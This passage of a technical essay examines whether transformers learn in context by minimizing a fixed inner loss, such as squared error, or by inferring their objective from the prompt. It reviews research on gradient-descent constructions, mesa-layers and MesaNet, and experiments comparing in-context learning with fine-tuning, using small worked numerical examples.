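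A circuit that switches among three hard-coded losses to suit the prompt still lets the prompt determine the form of the loss. Such a circuit could explain a model that answers 3, 0.9 or 1.2 from the same two demonstrations, depending on the instruction, but not one that could also follow an instruction to penalize overestimates twice as heavily as underestimates. A useful measure of retargetability is therefore the range of objectives that a prompt can make the model pursue, including objectives that never came up in training. Researchers have shown that transformers can select among algorithms in context, but two algorithms may minimize the same loss, so this alone does not show that transformers can select among losses.

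One of the designs by Behrouz and colleagues is an example of the second case, with a parameter inside the network. It uses the Huber loss, which squares errors up to a threshold and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. On the two points, a threshold of 4 or more gives the squared-error prediction of 3. Lowering the threshold to 3 limits the influence of the second demonstration and gives 2.4, and a threshold of 1 gives 0.9, the same as absolute error. A user can retarget the layer only if the network computes the threshold from the prompt. If the threshold is fixed in the weights, an engineer has to edit that number.

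*The ground of optimization*, an essay on what makes a process count as optimization, defines a system as retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different set of target states while it remains an optimizing system. Retargetability is a matter of degree. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because a few edits to its memory would make it take the vase somewhere else, but a ball rolling into a valley is not. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells. The Huber layer is nearly as easy to retarget as the robot. The squared-error layer is harder to retarget because it lacks an operation that the other losses need.

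But this definition concerns target states, and new data can change those without changing the loss. If the targets in the prompt are 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, the best weight moves from 2 to 3, so even the squared-error layer counts as easy to retarget. Nostalgebraist's stricter requirement is that the loss itself be replaceable.

The essay's first example of optimization, a short program that finds the square root of 2, would fail the stricter requirement. The program repeatedly moves an estimate x against the slope 4x(x² − 2). The programmer has written this slope, the derivative of (x² − 2)², into the code. The program still counts as an optimizing system under the essay's definition, because it recovers if someone overwrites the estimate partway through.

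The constructed attention layers also fail this test. After one layer, the test token in the two-point example holds −3, which stands for a prediction of 3. If we overwrite it with 0, the second layer still adds only −1.5, and further layers bring the prediction to 3 instead of 6, because they compute their corrections from the demonstrations alone. Without the overwrite, the layers reproduce the arithmetic of gradient descent, but ordinary gradient descent would recover from such a change because it computes each error from the current weight.

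### Redescribing an inferred objective as a fixed one

A defender of the fixed-objective account could reply that any inferred objective is a fixed objective at a higher level. Consider the loss

L(w, prompt) = (1/N) · Σ |w·xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ

where the model reads the exponent p from the prompt. With p = 2 this is squared error, with p = 1 it is absolute error, and as p grows the largest error dominates, which brings the solution close to that of worst-case error. The formula never changes, so we could say that the weights fix the loss and that p is just more data. In the same spirit, we could say that every obedient model has the fixed objective of doing what the prompt asks.

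This reply always works, so we learn nothing from it about a particular model. We can test the disagreement once someone names the fixed loss in advance. If the loss is squared error on the demonstrations, nothing else in the prompt should affect the answer. We can keep the two demonstrations the same, add an instruction to minimize absolute error, and see whether a model that had answered 3 now answers 0.9. If it does, squared error was the wrong loss. Someone could add p to the formula and still call the loss fixed, but they would be conceding that the prompt determines the loss form.

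An instruction is a better test than an outlier of whether a model infers its objective from the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists readings of 1, 2 and 9, and the model predicts 2. It may have switched to minimizing absolute error. Or it may have learned that readings are sometimes garbled and inferred that 9 is probably garbled, in which case a prediction near 2 could still have the lowest expected squared error. The data would then have changed the model's estimate of the noise but not its objective.

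The difference could also show up inside the network. If a model represents the exponent separately from the demonstrations, copying that representation from one run into another should change the answer predictably. If a model has learned to use p = 1 and p = 2, we can also test it on p = 4. It might succeed if it has one adjustable procedure, but if it has two hard-coded branches, neither would handle p = 4.

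The language-model loss, which nostalgebraist named as a possible fixed objective, is harder to rule out. An instruction to minimize absolute error is text, so it counts as data for that loss. Changing the instruction could therefore change the answer even if the objective is fixed. To test this explanation, we'd need to know what answer a gradient step on the text of the prompt would produce.

### Attention rewritten as a weight update

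Nostalgebraist's charge of vacuity is more damaging to a different line of work, which presents attention in general as gradient descent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that language models implicitly fine-tune themselves on their demonstrations. (Fine-tuning means further training on a chosen set of examples.) Their derivation builds on an older observation about linear layers. If gradient descent has changed a layer's weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, then ΔW is a sum of products, one for each training example, of an error signal eᵢ and an input xᵢ. For a new input x, the layer's output is therefore

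(W₀ + ΔW)·x = W₀·x + Σ eᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

The last term is linear attention. It compares the new input with each old input and adds up the old inputs' error signals, each weighted by the result of its comparison.

Dai and colleagues run this backwards. They drop the softmax and a scaling factor from ordinary attention and separate the demonstrations from the rest of the prompt. Let q be the query vector of the current token, and kᵢ and vᵢ the key and value vectors of each demonstration token. Then

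output ≈ W₀·q + Σ vᵢ·(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)·q

Here W₀ is what attention to the rest of the prompt would contribute without demonstrations. The demonstrations have the same effect as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to W₀. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors vᵢ "meta-gradients".

In real gradient descent, though, the error signals come from differentiating a loss, and Dai and colleagues don't name one. We can work out which loss would produce this update:

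L(W) = −Σ vᵢ·(W·kᵢ)

This is the dot-product loss, which falls as W·kᵢ moves further in the direction of vᵢ. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) confirm that linear attention without normalization is exactly gradient descent on such a loss. Behrouz and colleagues assign the same loss to unnormalized linear attention.

The dot-product loss has no minimum. If we use the inputs of the two-point example as keys and the targets as values, the loss averaged over the demonstrations is −½ · (2w + 8w) = −5w. Its slope is −5, the same as for squared error at w = 0, so the first step also predicts 3. But the slope is −5 at every w, so each step adds 3 to the prediction. The second step gives 6, which happens to be the right answer, and the next two give 9 and 12. With squared error, the steps shrink as the errors do.

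The loss also doesn't predict anything about the model, because the equation holds for any keys and values, including those of an untrained network with random weights or a prompt full of gibberish. It doesn't compare a prediction with a label. Each token supplies its own key and value, so the words of a film review and the label "Positive" add one product each. By contrast, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues requires the values to equal the errors w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ. Training could have produced other weights, so their claim could have turned out false.

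Later versions remove some of the approximations but don't fix this problem. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) keeps the softmax and derives an equivalent gradient step for a model that first transforms its inputs. The paper likens the loss to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related items similar representations. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates the equivalence for "some differentiable loss" that meets mild conditions. If many losses meet them, we can't use the equivalence to identify which one a model uses.

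The best case for the rewriting is that it suggested an improvement, but that improvement doesn't show that the original attention was performing gradient descent. Dai and colleagues designed a form of attention with a term analogous to momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries over part of the earlier steps. In models with 350 million weights, it raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the added term is a running average of the value vectors that ignores keys and queries, whereas momentum applied to the weight update would have kept the keys and depended on the query. Dai and colleagues note that their term gives more influence to recent tokens, which is already known to help language models.

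They also list four properties that in-context learning shares with fine-tuning: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, process them in the same order, and act on attention. A critic on an alignment forum pointed out in 2023 that the first property restates the thesis and that the others follow from how the researchers set up the comparison, such as by restricting fine-tuning to the key and value matrices. This objection doesn't apply to their measurements on pretrained models, which could have come out differently. The critic was unconvinced by those too, because any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble random noise.

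### Context rewritten as a change to the feed-forward weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewriting that doesn't need linear attention. After attention, a transformer layer applies a feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. The prompt affects this product by changing what attention outputs. We could get the same product by leaving out the prompt and changing W.

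With single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, suppose attention outputs 2 without the demonstrations and 3 with them, and W is 4. With the demonstrations the product is 4 × 3 = 12. Without them, we get 12 by raising W to 6. For vectors, many changes to W would work, and the smallest is

ΔW = W·(a′ − a)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the output of attention without the demonstrations and a′ the output with them. With an extra correction for connections that bypass the feed-forward network, this works exactly for a whole stack of layers. In a 10-layer transformer, the two ways of computing the outputs agreed to within about 0.000001.

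Adding the tokens of a prompt one at a time gives a series of weight changes, and Dherin and colleagues write each as a gradient step. If a token changes W by G and the step size is h, the loss is

L(W) = −trace(Gᵀ·W) / h

where the trace is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the example with single numbers, G is 2 and h is ¼, so the loss is −8W. Its slope is −8, and a step of ¼ moves W from 4 to 6, as it should. But we had to know the change before we could write down the loss. By the same method, a deposit of 50 into a bank account is a gradient step on the loss −50 × balance. Like the dot-product loss, this one has no minimum, and it also changes with every token in the prompt and every new query.

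Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way. They argue that the interesting part is the gradient, which measures how much each token changes the output of attention, and they give two reasons to think it can track a real objective.

In the special case of linear attention with suitably chosen weights, the changes add up to a single gradient step on squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The model computes each change from the starting weight, so it doesn't update on one demonstration before learning from the next. With a step size of 0.1 on the summed loss, our two demonstrations raise the weight by 0.2 and 0.8, to 1. A learner that updated after the first demonstration would make a smaller error on the second and end at 0.92.

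The other reason is an experiment by Dherin and colleagues, who took a transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the demonstrations from a prompt. Fine-tuning lowered the test error much as reading the prompt did, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. The algebra did not guarantee this match, so it counts as evidence. But this network had already been trained to achieve a low squared error on exactly such prompts, so we can't assume that the match extends to text.

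Dherin and colleagues also applied their formula to a recurrent network, which reads a prompt token by token into a fixed-size memory. Its weight changes did not settle down as the prompt grew, and they use this to explain why such networks learn poorly in context. Yet each change is also a gradient step on its own linear loss. Since the gradient descent description fits both networks that learn well and networks that don't, the useful information comes from measuring the changes.

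### From words to a loss

The forum critic also raised the more basic problem that few-shot questions are ambiguous without the few demonstrations that precede them. A model given only "What is the capital of Germany?" could reasonably continue with "Berlin", another quiz question or a complaint about geography. The critic argued that the model has already learned that Berlin is the capital, and the demonstrations only need to show that the user wants a true answer. Regression prompts don't have this ambiguity, because they contain the whole dataset and the network has trained only on regression.

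This is close to the task-inference account, but it doesn't rule out a fixed loss. Suppose a network represents words as vectors and uses squared error to fit a map from countries to capitals. A map that returned another question or a complaint would fit the pairs France–Paris and England–London poorly, so the data alone would resolve the ambiguity.

However, the network would first have to pick out "France" as an input and "Paris" as its target, in a sentence where most words are neither. It would also need a sensible measure of error, since "Munich" is as wrong an answer as "banana" even if it is closer to "Berlin". The critic was disappointed that von Oswald and colleagues didn't explain how a model turns such a prompt into a mathematical problem. Dai and colleagues don't explain it either, because their formula applies to all tokens alike. The language-model loss avoids at least the first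 difficulty, since every token in a text is already a target for the tokens before it.

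## Does next-token training produce a fixed inner loss, and how far can such a loss go?

Language models train on next-token prediction, not on prompts that alternate inputs and targets. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) tested whether next-token training also leads a transformer to lower an inner loss.

They trained small transformers on sequences of vectors instead of text. In the simplest task, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus some noise. Each sequence has a new W, a random rotation or reflection, so a network cannot store W in its weights and has to work it out from the sequence. The training loss was the squared error of the prediction at every position.

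### From a sequence to a regression problem

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that the trained network works in two stages. Its early layers join neighboring tokens into pairs of inputs and targets. Its later layers then fit a temporary linear model Φ to those pairs by lowering

L(Φ) = ½ · Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φ·sᵢ‖²

and apply Φ to the latest token. With single numbers, the sequence 1, 2, 4 gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the same two points as in the earlier examples. The best Φ is 2, so the prediction after 4 is 8. The 2 in the middle serves as both a target and an input.

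Stacking several of the gradient-step layers described earlier would not work well here. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, which makes the stacked method biased and slow. The researchers therefore constructed an alternative that rescales the latest input before using it. The least-squares prediction is

(Σ sᵢ·sᵢ₊₁) · (latest input / Σ sᵢ²) = 10 × (4/5) = 8

Linear attention cannot divide, but it can approach 4/5 through multiplication and addition. If we start from x = 0 and apply x ← x − 0.1·(5x − 4) three times, we get 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and multiplying by 10 gives predictions of 4, 6 and 7. Gradient descent on Φ with a step size of 0.1 would make the same predictions. A trained network can converge faster by using a different step size in each layer and adding momentum.

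### What the trained networks compute

The evidence for the first stage is strong. In a seven-layer softmax transformer, a linear probe on the first layer's output recovered the previous token almost perfectly, but not tokens further back. The first layer attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of their content.

A second task tested the theory by showing the network only 5 numbers at a time, computed from a hidden state of 15, so a single observation no longer determined the next one. According to the theory, the network should then combine at least three observations, and probes did recover several earlier tokens. In a third task, with nonlinear dynamics, the early feed-forward layers learned features similar to those that generated the data, which reduces the problem to a linear fit on those features.

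The clearest result for the second stage again comes from a single linear attention layer. When the researchers supplied ready-made pairs, next-token training produced a layer that matched one gradient step almost exactly, in both loss and weights.

A six-layer linear network was harder to interpret. Its weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head, and averaging the compressed weights with the trained ones barely changed the loss. But the researchers had read those 16 numbers off the trained network, so the compression shows that the network computes something simple but doesn't identify the computation. They acknowledge that the compressed formula is hard to connect to their construction, and rely on two other findings instead. The network's error closely matched that of six steps of the constructed method, which they had tuned for accuracy, not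 to imitate the network. Probes also recovered both the next token and the rescaled input more accurately from deeper layers.

Full softmax transformers gave similar results. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the vectors were long enough, replacing any layer after the first made little difference, but a linear layer could not replace the first, which does the pairing. This counts against a rival explanation based on induction heads, two-layer circuits that look for an earlier token resembling the current one and copy what followed it. Induction heads need the softmax to pick out the best match, and this matching gets much less accurate as the vectors get longer, while least squares loses little accuracy.

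A control experiment makes the probe results more convincing. When every training sequence used the same W, a single layer did far better than a gradient step could. Its weights looked less orderly, and in a six-layer network the probes for the rescaled input barely improved with depth. These networks had apparently memorized W. So in these experiments, next-token training produced an inner loss only when W changed from sequence to sequence.

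The squared error itself is less informative, as it was for the regression networks, because any network that did well in this training would resemble least squares. The new result is that next-token training can lead a network to build the regression problem as well as solve it.

### Reusing the algorithm on demonstrations

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and targets alternate. The networks had never been trained on this layout, yet their errors fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks also learned a second task placed after the first in the same prompt.

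However, they kept pairing every token with the next one. Suppose the prompt is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, where 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 are demonstrations and 3 is the test input. The pairing rule also produces 2 → 2 and 4 → 3, which mean nothing. Least squares on all four pairs gives

Φ = (2 + 4 + 8 + 12) / (1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 26/25 = 1.04

and predicts 3.12 instead of 6. In the actual experiment the inputs were random and independent, so the false pairs had no consistent direction. They still pull the fit toward zero. In a long prompt, least squares on all the pairs would settle on about half the correct weights.

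The false pairs also explain why the networks' errors rose briefly before they fell, an "early ascent" that has also been seen in large language models. Ordinary least squares showed it too when the researchers gave it the same false pairs. They claim only to have found one cause of early ascent, which seems right, since language models may have others.

I think this failure is some of the best evidence for the fixed-objective account in these networks. The prompt supplied new data, but it did not change which tokens the networks treated as inputs and which as targets. A network that worked out the layout from the prompt would have dropped the false pairs. However, training had never rewarded these networks for doing so.

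The researchers partly fixed the problem without changing the network's weights. They inserted a separator token after each demonstration and trained only that token's vector. Errors fell considerably, and a trained prefix of 20 tokens seemed to help further with the first few demonstrations. A suitable prompt can therefore improve the fit a fixed procedure produces, but finding one here took 5,000 training steps.

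### When training provably reaches a gradient step

These experiments don't show which data lead to a gradient step. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, answered this question for a single linear attention layer that receives ready-made pairs. Their sequences have no noise, and W is diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates from token to token but keeps its size. The results depend on the distribution of the first token.

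Their main condition requires the product of one coordinate of the first token and any powers of up to three others to average zero. It also requires certain higher moments to be finite and the same for every coordinate. Coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero meet this condition. Under it, training from a simple diagonal starting point converges to one gradient step on squared error from W = 0.

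The condition keeps the coordinates from interfering with each other during training. It fails if every sequence starts with a vector of ones. Zheng and colleagues proved that training then doesn't lead to a plain gradient step, and in their simulations it led to something closer to a preconditioned step.

Even when training does reach a gradient step, the step may predict badly. Suppose some coordinate of the first token is x. In a long sequence, one step from zero predicts the right value for that coordinate multiplied by c·x², where c is the learned step size. The ideal c would be 1/x², but x varies between sequences and the layer has only one c. The average squared error, E[x²·(1 − c·x²)²], is lowest at

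c = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶]

For a normal distribution with variance σ², this is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²). Since x² averages σ², the predictions average a fifth of the right values. Sequences that start with large values dominate the squared error, so training settles on a step that is too small for most other sequences.

For the layer to recover the sequence, c·x² must essentially always equal 1. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the first token has a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size. Common distributions such as the normal distribution don't meet this condition.

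The problem here comes from stopping after one gradient step. Fully minimizing the same squared error would recover W once the sequence was long enough, so an inner loss of fixed form can perform much better than a single step suggests.

### Layers with an inner loss built in

Von Oswald and colleagues designed a layer that performs the full minimization, which they call the mesa-layer. Like ordinary attention, it computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each token using learned projections. It then finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

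½ · Σ ‖vᵢ − Φ·kᵢ‖² + a penalty on the size of Φ

over all tokens so far, and outputs Φ·q. The engineers chose squared error and wrote the procedure that minimizes it. Training sets the projections and the strength of the penalty, so it determines what the layer treats as inputs and targets.

On the synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer beat seven-layer softmax transformers. The researchers also trained two- and four-layer networks on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They kept softmax in the first layer, to do the pairing, and varied the layer type in the rest. Mesa-layers beat linear attention in every configuration. They essentially matched softmax in the two-layer networks and came close in the four-layer ones.

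This first version had to process tokens one at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) solved the minimization with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative procedure that can handle many positions in parallel. It also added gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from each token. An input gate sets how much a new pair counts, and a forget gate sets how quickly older pairs lose weight. The inner loss becomes a sum of squared errors whose weights depend on the text.

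Other designs also train a small model as they read. Sun, Li and colleagues introduced test-time training layers in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). Such a layer's memory is a small model, either linear or a two-layer neural network, which the layer updates by gradient steps on a self-supervised loss that needs no labels. The layer can first corrupt each token to make the learning problem nontrivial (*One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, 2025). These updates form an inner loop, and ordinary training of the larger network forms the outer loop. A two-layer memory can fit curves that a linear memory cannot, but it doesn't give the prompt any more control over the loss.

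Von Oswald and colleagues describe several related architectures in the same terms. DeltaNet takes one gradient step on the squared error of the latest pair. Longhorn minimizes that error plus a penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Titans, by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, adds momentum to gradient steps on batches of tokens, and Atlas uses the squared error over a sliding window of recent tokens. The absolute-error and Huber designs from the previous section belong to the MIRAS framework. In all of these, engineers choose the form of the loss before training.

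### How they compare with softmax attention

The MesaNet experiments allow a fairly clean comparison because the researchers changed only the layer that mixes information between tokens. Every model had about a billion weights, trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, and had its learning rate tuned separately. One baseline, gated linear attention, takes a gradient step on the dot-product loss and has forget gates. Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with forget gates.

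| Layer | Inner loss | Minimization | Perplexity (lower is better) | Recall (%) | Word scrambling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Dot product, latest pair | One step | 14.03 | 39.64 | 7.29 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error, latest pair | One step | 13.87 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| Mesa-layer | Squared error, all pairs so far | Nearly complete | 13.79 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Softmax attention | None built in | None built in | 13.79 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

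Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the language-model loss, here averaged over six collections of text. In the recall tests, the model must retrieve information that appears in the prompt. In the word-scrambling tests, it gets 100 demonstrations of putting a word's letters back in order.

The mesa-layer matched softmax attention on perplexity and beat it on word scrambling, although no model did well on that task. It was over 10 percentage points worse at recall and also did worse at translation from 50 demonstrations. In models with 400 million weights, its translations scored 3.83 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 5.89 for softmax attention.

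The small differences between the first two rows come mostly from the form of the loss. Replacing one step on the latest pair with nearly complete minimization over all pairs also brought only modest gains, and it takes a lot of computation. The models in the table used 30 conjugate gradient steps at every token, though a rule that stopped once the solution was good enough performed about as well with an average of 9.

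Limited memory is the most likely reason for the gap in recall. Softmax attention keeps every earlier token available, while the mesa-layer compresses them into fixed-size matrices. Each key has 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be orthogonal to each other, and stored pairs start to interfere beyond that number. Restricting softmax attention to the latest 1,024 tokens reduced its recall to 40.84%, slightly below the mesa-layer's. I would therefore not take the gap as evidence that language models need a variable loss.

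RegBench is a smaller test that more directly measures what a model can infer from its prompt. It gives the model strings from an artificial language whose grammar was not in the training data, then tests whether the model can continue them grammatically. MesaNet did about as well as transformers and better than the other recurrent networks. It can therefore pick up new rules from context even though its layers always minimize squared error.

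### What a fixed loss form leaves open

These results weaken the argument that language models must infer their objective from the prompt because they handle too many different tasks in context to be using one hard-coded loss. MesaNet handles many of these tasks even though each of its mesa-layers has a hard-coded squared-error loss.

It can do this because squared error applies to keys and values, not to words. This could resolve both difficulties with the countries and capitals in the previous section. Input gates could pick out the inputs and targets by giving irrelevant words little weight. Learned projections could make squared error a sensible measure by representing cities so that a small error goes with a correct answer. The network also solves many such problems at once, because every attention head has its own keys and values. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in almost every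 layer, one or two heads had problems that got harder as the text got longer, while the other heads' problems stayed easy.

Gates can even make squared error behave like a different loss. Take the readings 1, 2 and 9 again, and suppose a layer is looking for the best single guess. With equal weights, squared error gives the mean, 4. If the third reading gets a weight of 1/7, the best guess becomes

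(1 + 2 + 9/7) / (1 + 1 + 1/7) = 2

which is the median, the answer that absolute error would give. If earlier layers read an instruction and adjusted the gates to match, the network as a whole would follow a new objective while the mesa-layer kept minimizing its weighted squared error. Nobody has shown that trained MesaNets do this, but the possibility means that a fixed loss inside a layer doesn't imply a fixed objective for the model.

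Nostalgebraist's point still holds for the layer itself. No prompt can give a mesa-layer a different loss to minimize, so it is not retargetable in that strict sense. If its gates imitated absolute error, the explanation would have to include whatever computed the gates.

MesaNet's success also doesn't show that ordinary transformers work this way. A mesa-layer minimizes squared error because engineers programmed it to, and it would do so even with random projections. Softmax attention has no such procedure built in, so we'd have to find one in the trained weights. Von Oswald and colleagues say their results on the Pile cannot settle whether standard transformers do this, though they find the mesa-layers' performance suggestive. I find it only weakly suggestive, since different computations can produce the same score.

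The MesaNet results include a sign that MesaNet and the transformer reach their predictions differently. Their average perplexity is equal, but MesaNet predicts better than the transformer early in a text, up to somewhere past the 512th token, and worse after that. Differences in memory could explain this pattern even if both models lowered the same kind of loss, so it doesn't rule out an inner loss in ordinary transformers.

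## Do pretrained language models learn in context as if by gradient steps on the language-model loss?

If a pretrained language model lowers a fixed loss as it reads a prompt, the obvious candidate is the language-model loss, because training already lowered that loss and it doesn't require the model to pick out inputs and targets. If so, reading a text should change the model's later predictions in roughly the same way as a few gradient steps on that text. Researchers can test this by putting a text in one copy's prompt, fine-tuning another copy on the same text, and comparing their predictions.

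The two copies should assign similar probabilities to the next token and have similar activations, the vectors their layers compute. The order of the demonstrations should affect both equally. They should also generalize alike, so that if one copy can draw a conclusion from the text, the other can too.

Finally, surprising text should change a model more than predictable text. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the actual next token had probability p, and a gradient step on −log p adjusts the scores directly, that token's score rises by

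step size × (1 − p)

After a token appears, its score rises by 0.1 times the step size if the model had given it a probability of 0.9, and by almost ten times as much if the model had given it a probability of 0.01.

The hypothesis has two versions. In the first, in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the model's own weights, as in the form of attention that Dai and colleagues derived. In the second, which von Oswald and colleagues found, the gradient steps apply to a small temporary model held in the token vectors. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two and calls the first the strong correspondence. Fine-tuning experiments mostly test the strong version, because nobody knows where in a language model to look for the temporary model.

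### The order of the demonstrations

Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the demonstrations before each step, so their order makes no difference. In-context learning does depend on their order, often heavily. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) conclude from this difference that the two cannot be equivalent.

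Deutch and colleagues reply that order matters when gradient descent is applied to one demonstration at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Suppose a model with a single weight, starting at 0, is given two conflicting demonstrations: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 1 with y = 4. With a step size of 0.5, averaging the two gradients gives a weight of 1.5 in either order. If the model learns from y = 2 first, the weight moves to 1 and then to 2.5. If it learns from y = 4 first, the weight moves to 2 and stays there.

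Shen and colleagues also tested this possibility. They gave LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, eight demonstrations from AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic. They tried ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied considerably more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two methods whose results can depend on the order of the examples.

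This rules out a close match with those particular fine-tuning runs, but how much order matters depends on the step size. In the one-weight example, the two orders end 0.5 apart with a step size of 0.5 and 0.02 apart with a step size of 0.1. An inner learner that took large steps could be very sensitive to order. These models also process each demonstration without access to later ones, so order would probably affect even a rough imitation of averaged gradient descent. The argument works against exact equivalence, which Shen and colleagues set out to test, but is weaker against approximate equivalence.

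### Next-token probabilities

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning on four datasets: AGNews, one of film reviews, and two about whether one statement follows from another. They used one, two, four or eight demonstrations. For fine-tuning, they tried several step sizes and went through the demonstrations 200 times. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods had in common, and how well the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed.

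The copies differed on all three measures. Shuffling the demonstrations, which the researchers used as a baseline, changed in-context learning's top ten tokens much less than switching to fine-tuning did. In-context learning was generally more accurate than fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on eight demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 49% across the four datasets. With 512 demonstrations, it rose to between 65% and 75%, which the researchers describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer demonstrations.

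One of their control experiments makes the overlap results hard to interpret. When they compared copies fine-tuned with different step sizes and numbers of passes, most pairs also had few top tokens in common. Since even two gradient-descent runs can have low overlap, a low overlap with in-context learning shows that the model isn't imitating those particular runs, but not that it takes no gradient steps.

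Going through eight examples 200 times is also an unlikely model of a forward pass. It makes overfitting likely, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge when they explain the low accuracy. They computed the fine-tuning loss only on the labels, whereas the language-model loss would have included the words of the news stories and reviews, which make up most of the text. So their experiment tests a slightly different hypothesis from the one about the language-model loss, and fine-tuning on the full text might have changed the outputs differently.

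### Activations and weights

Dai and colleagues reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning change a model's activations in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurements on a 1.3-billion-weight model of the same kind and found that the original methods overstated the similarity.

One of these measurements uses the output of each attention layer in three conditions: without demonstrations, with demonstrations, and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the first output from each of the other two gives two changes, whose directions can then be compared. Dai and colleagues scaled all three outputs to the same length before subtracting, which creates similarity where there is none. Suppose the original output is a vector z of length 1, and the other two conditions each add an unrelated random vector of length √3, called r and r′. The two changes have nothing in common, so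 their cosine similarity is about 0. But z + r and z + r′ both have length 2, so after scaling, the changes become

(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2  and  (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both now contain −z, and their similarity is ¼. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The other measurement compared the attention scores themselves instead of how they had changed. Two copies of a model will have similar scores simply because neither has moved far from the original. Comparing the changes lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.27.

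Deutch and colleagues then ran the corrected measurements on a transformer with random weights. It can't learn in context, so learned optimization can't explain any similarity it shows. On five datasets, its attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.09, the same as in the trained model. For attention scores, the average was higher in the trained model (0.22 against 0.15), but most of that gap came from one dataset. The similarity that Dai and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence for implicit fine-tuning.

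More recent models also show a mismatch. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They collected activations for 100 test cases with demonstrations in the prompt, fine-tuned the models on the same demonstrations until the loss stopped improving, and collected activations again without demonstrations. The two sets of activations differed most in the middle layers and least in the first and last. They suggest that the outer layers process individual tokens, while the middle layers process the demonstrations as a whole.

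The two methods also differed in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With four examples, the larger Qwen model answered 66% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly in context, and its confidence was off by 7 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning, it answered 52% correctly and its confidence was off by 29 points. In these experiments, fine-tuned models were sometimes more accurate but usually less well calibrated.

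Mishra and colleagues then trained the model's weights to reproduce the activations from in-context learning before fine-tuning on the correct answers. On film reviews, this gave 90% accuracy, compared with 65% for fine-tuning alone, and the activations became much more like those from in-context learning. Changing the weights can therefore reproduce at least part of the demonstrations' effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers doesn't produce that change, which suggests that the mismatch comes from the objective that the gradient steps minimize rather than from a limit on what changing the weights can achieve.

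Shen and colleagues also argued that the weights of real models look nothing like the hand-built ones. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size, while LLaMA has far fewer entries near zero. I don't find this persuasive, because if we rotate the vectors at the token positions and adjust the matrices to match, the layer does exactly the same computation with hardly any zeros. Their stronger objection is that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations, since a language model would have to get that number, or some substitute for it, from the prompt.

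### Reversed facts and new grammars

In-context learning and fine-tuning differ most clearly when a question reverses the order of a stated fact. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she directed. At test time, the model saw the description and had to favor the right name over three wrong ones.

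With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. It always preferred names that had come after descriptions in the training data, and these were wrong.

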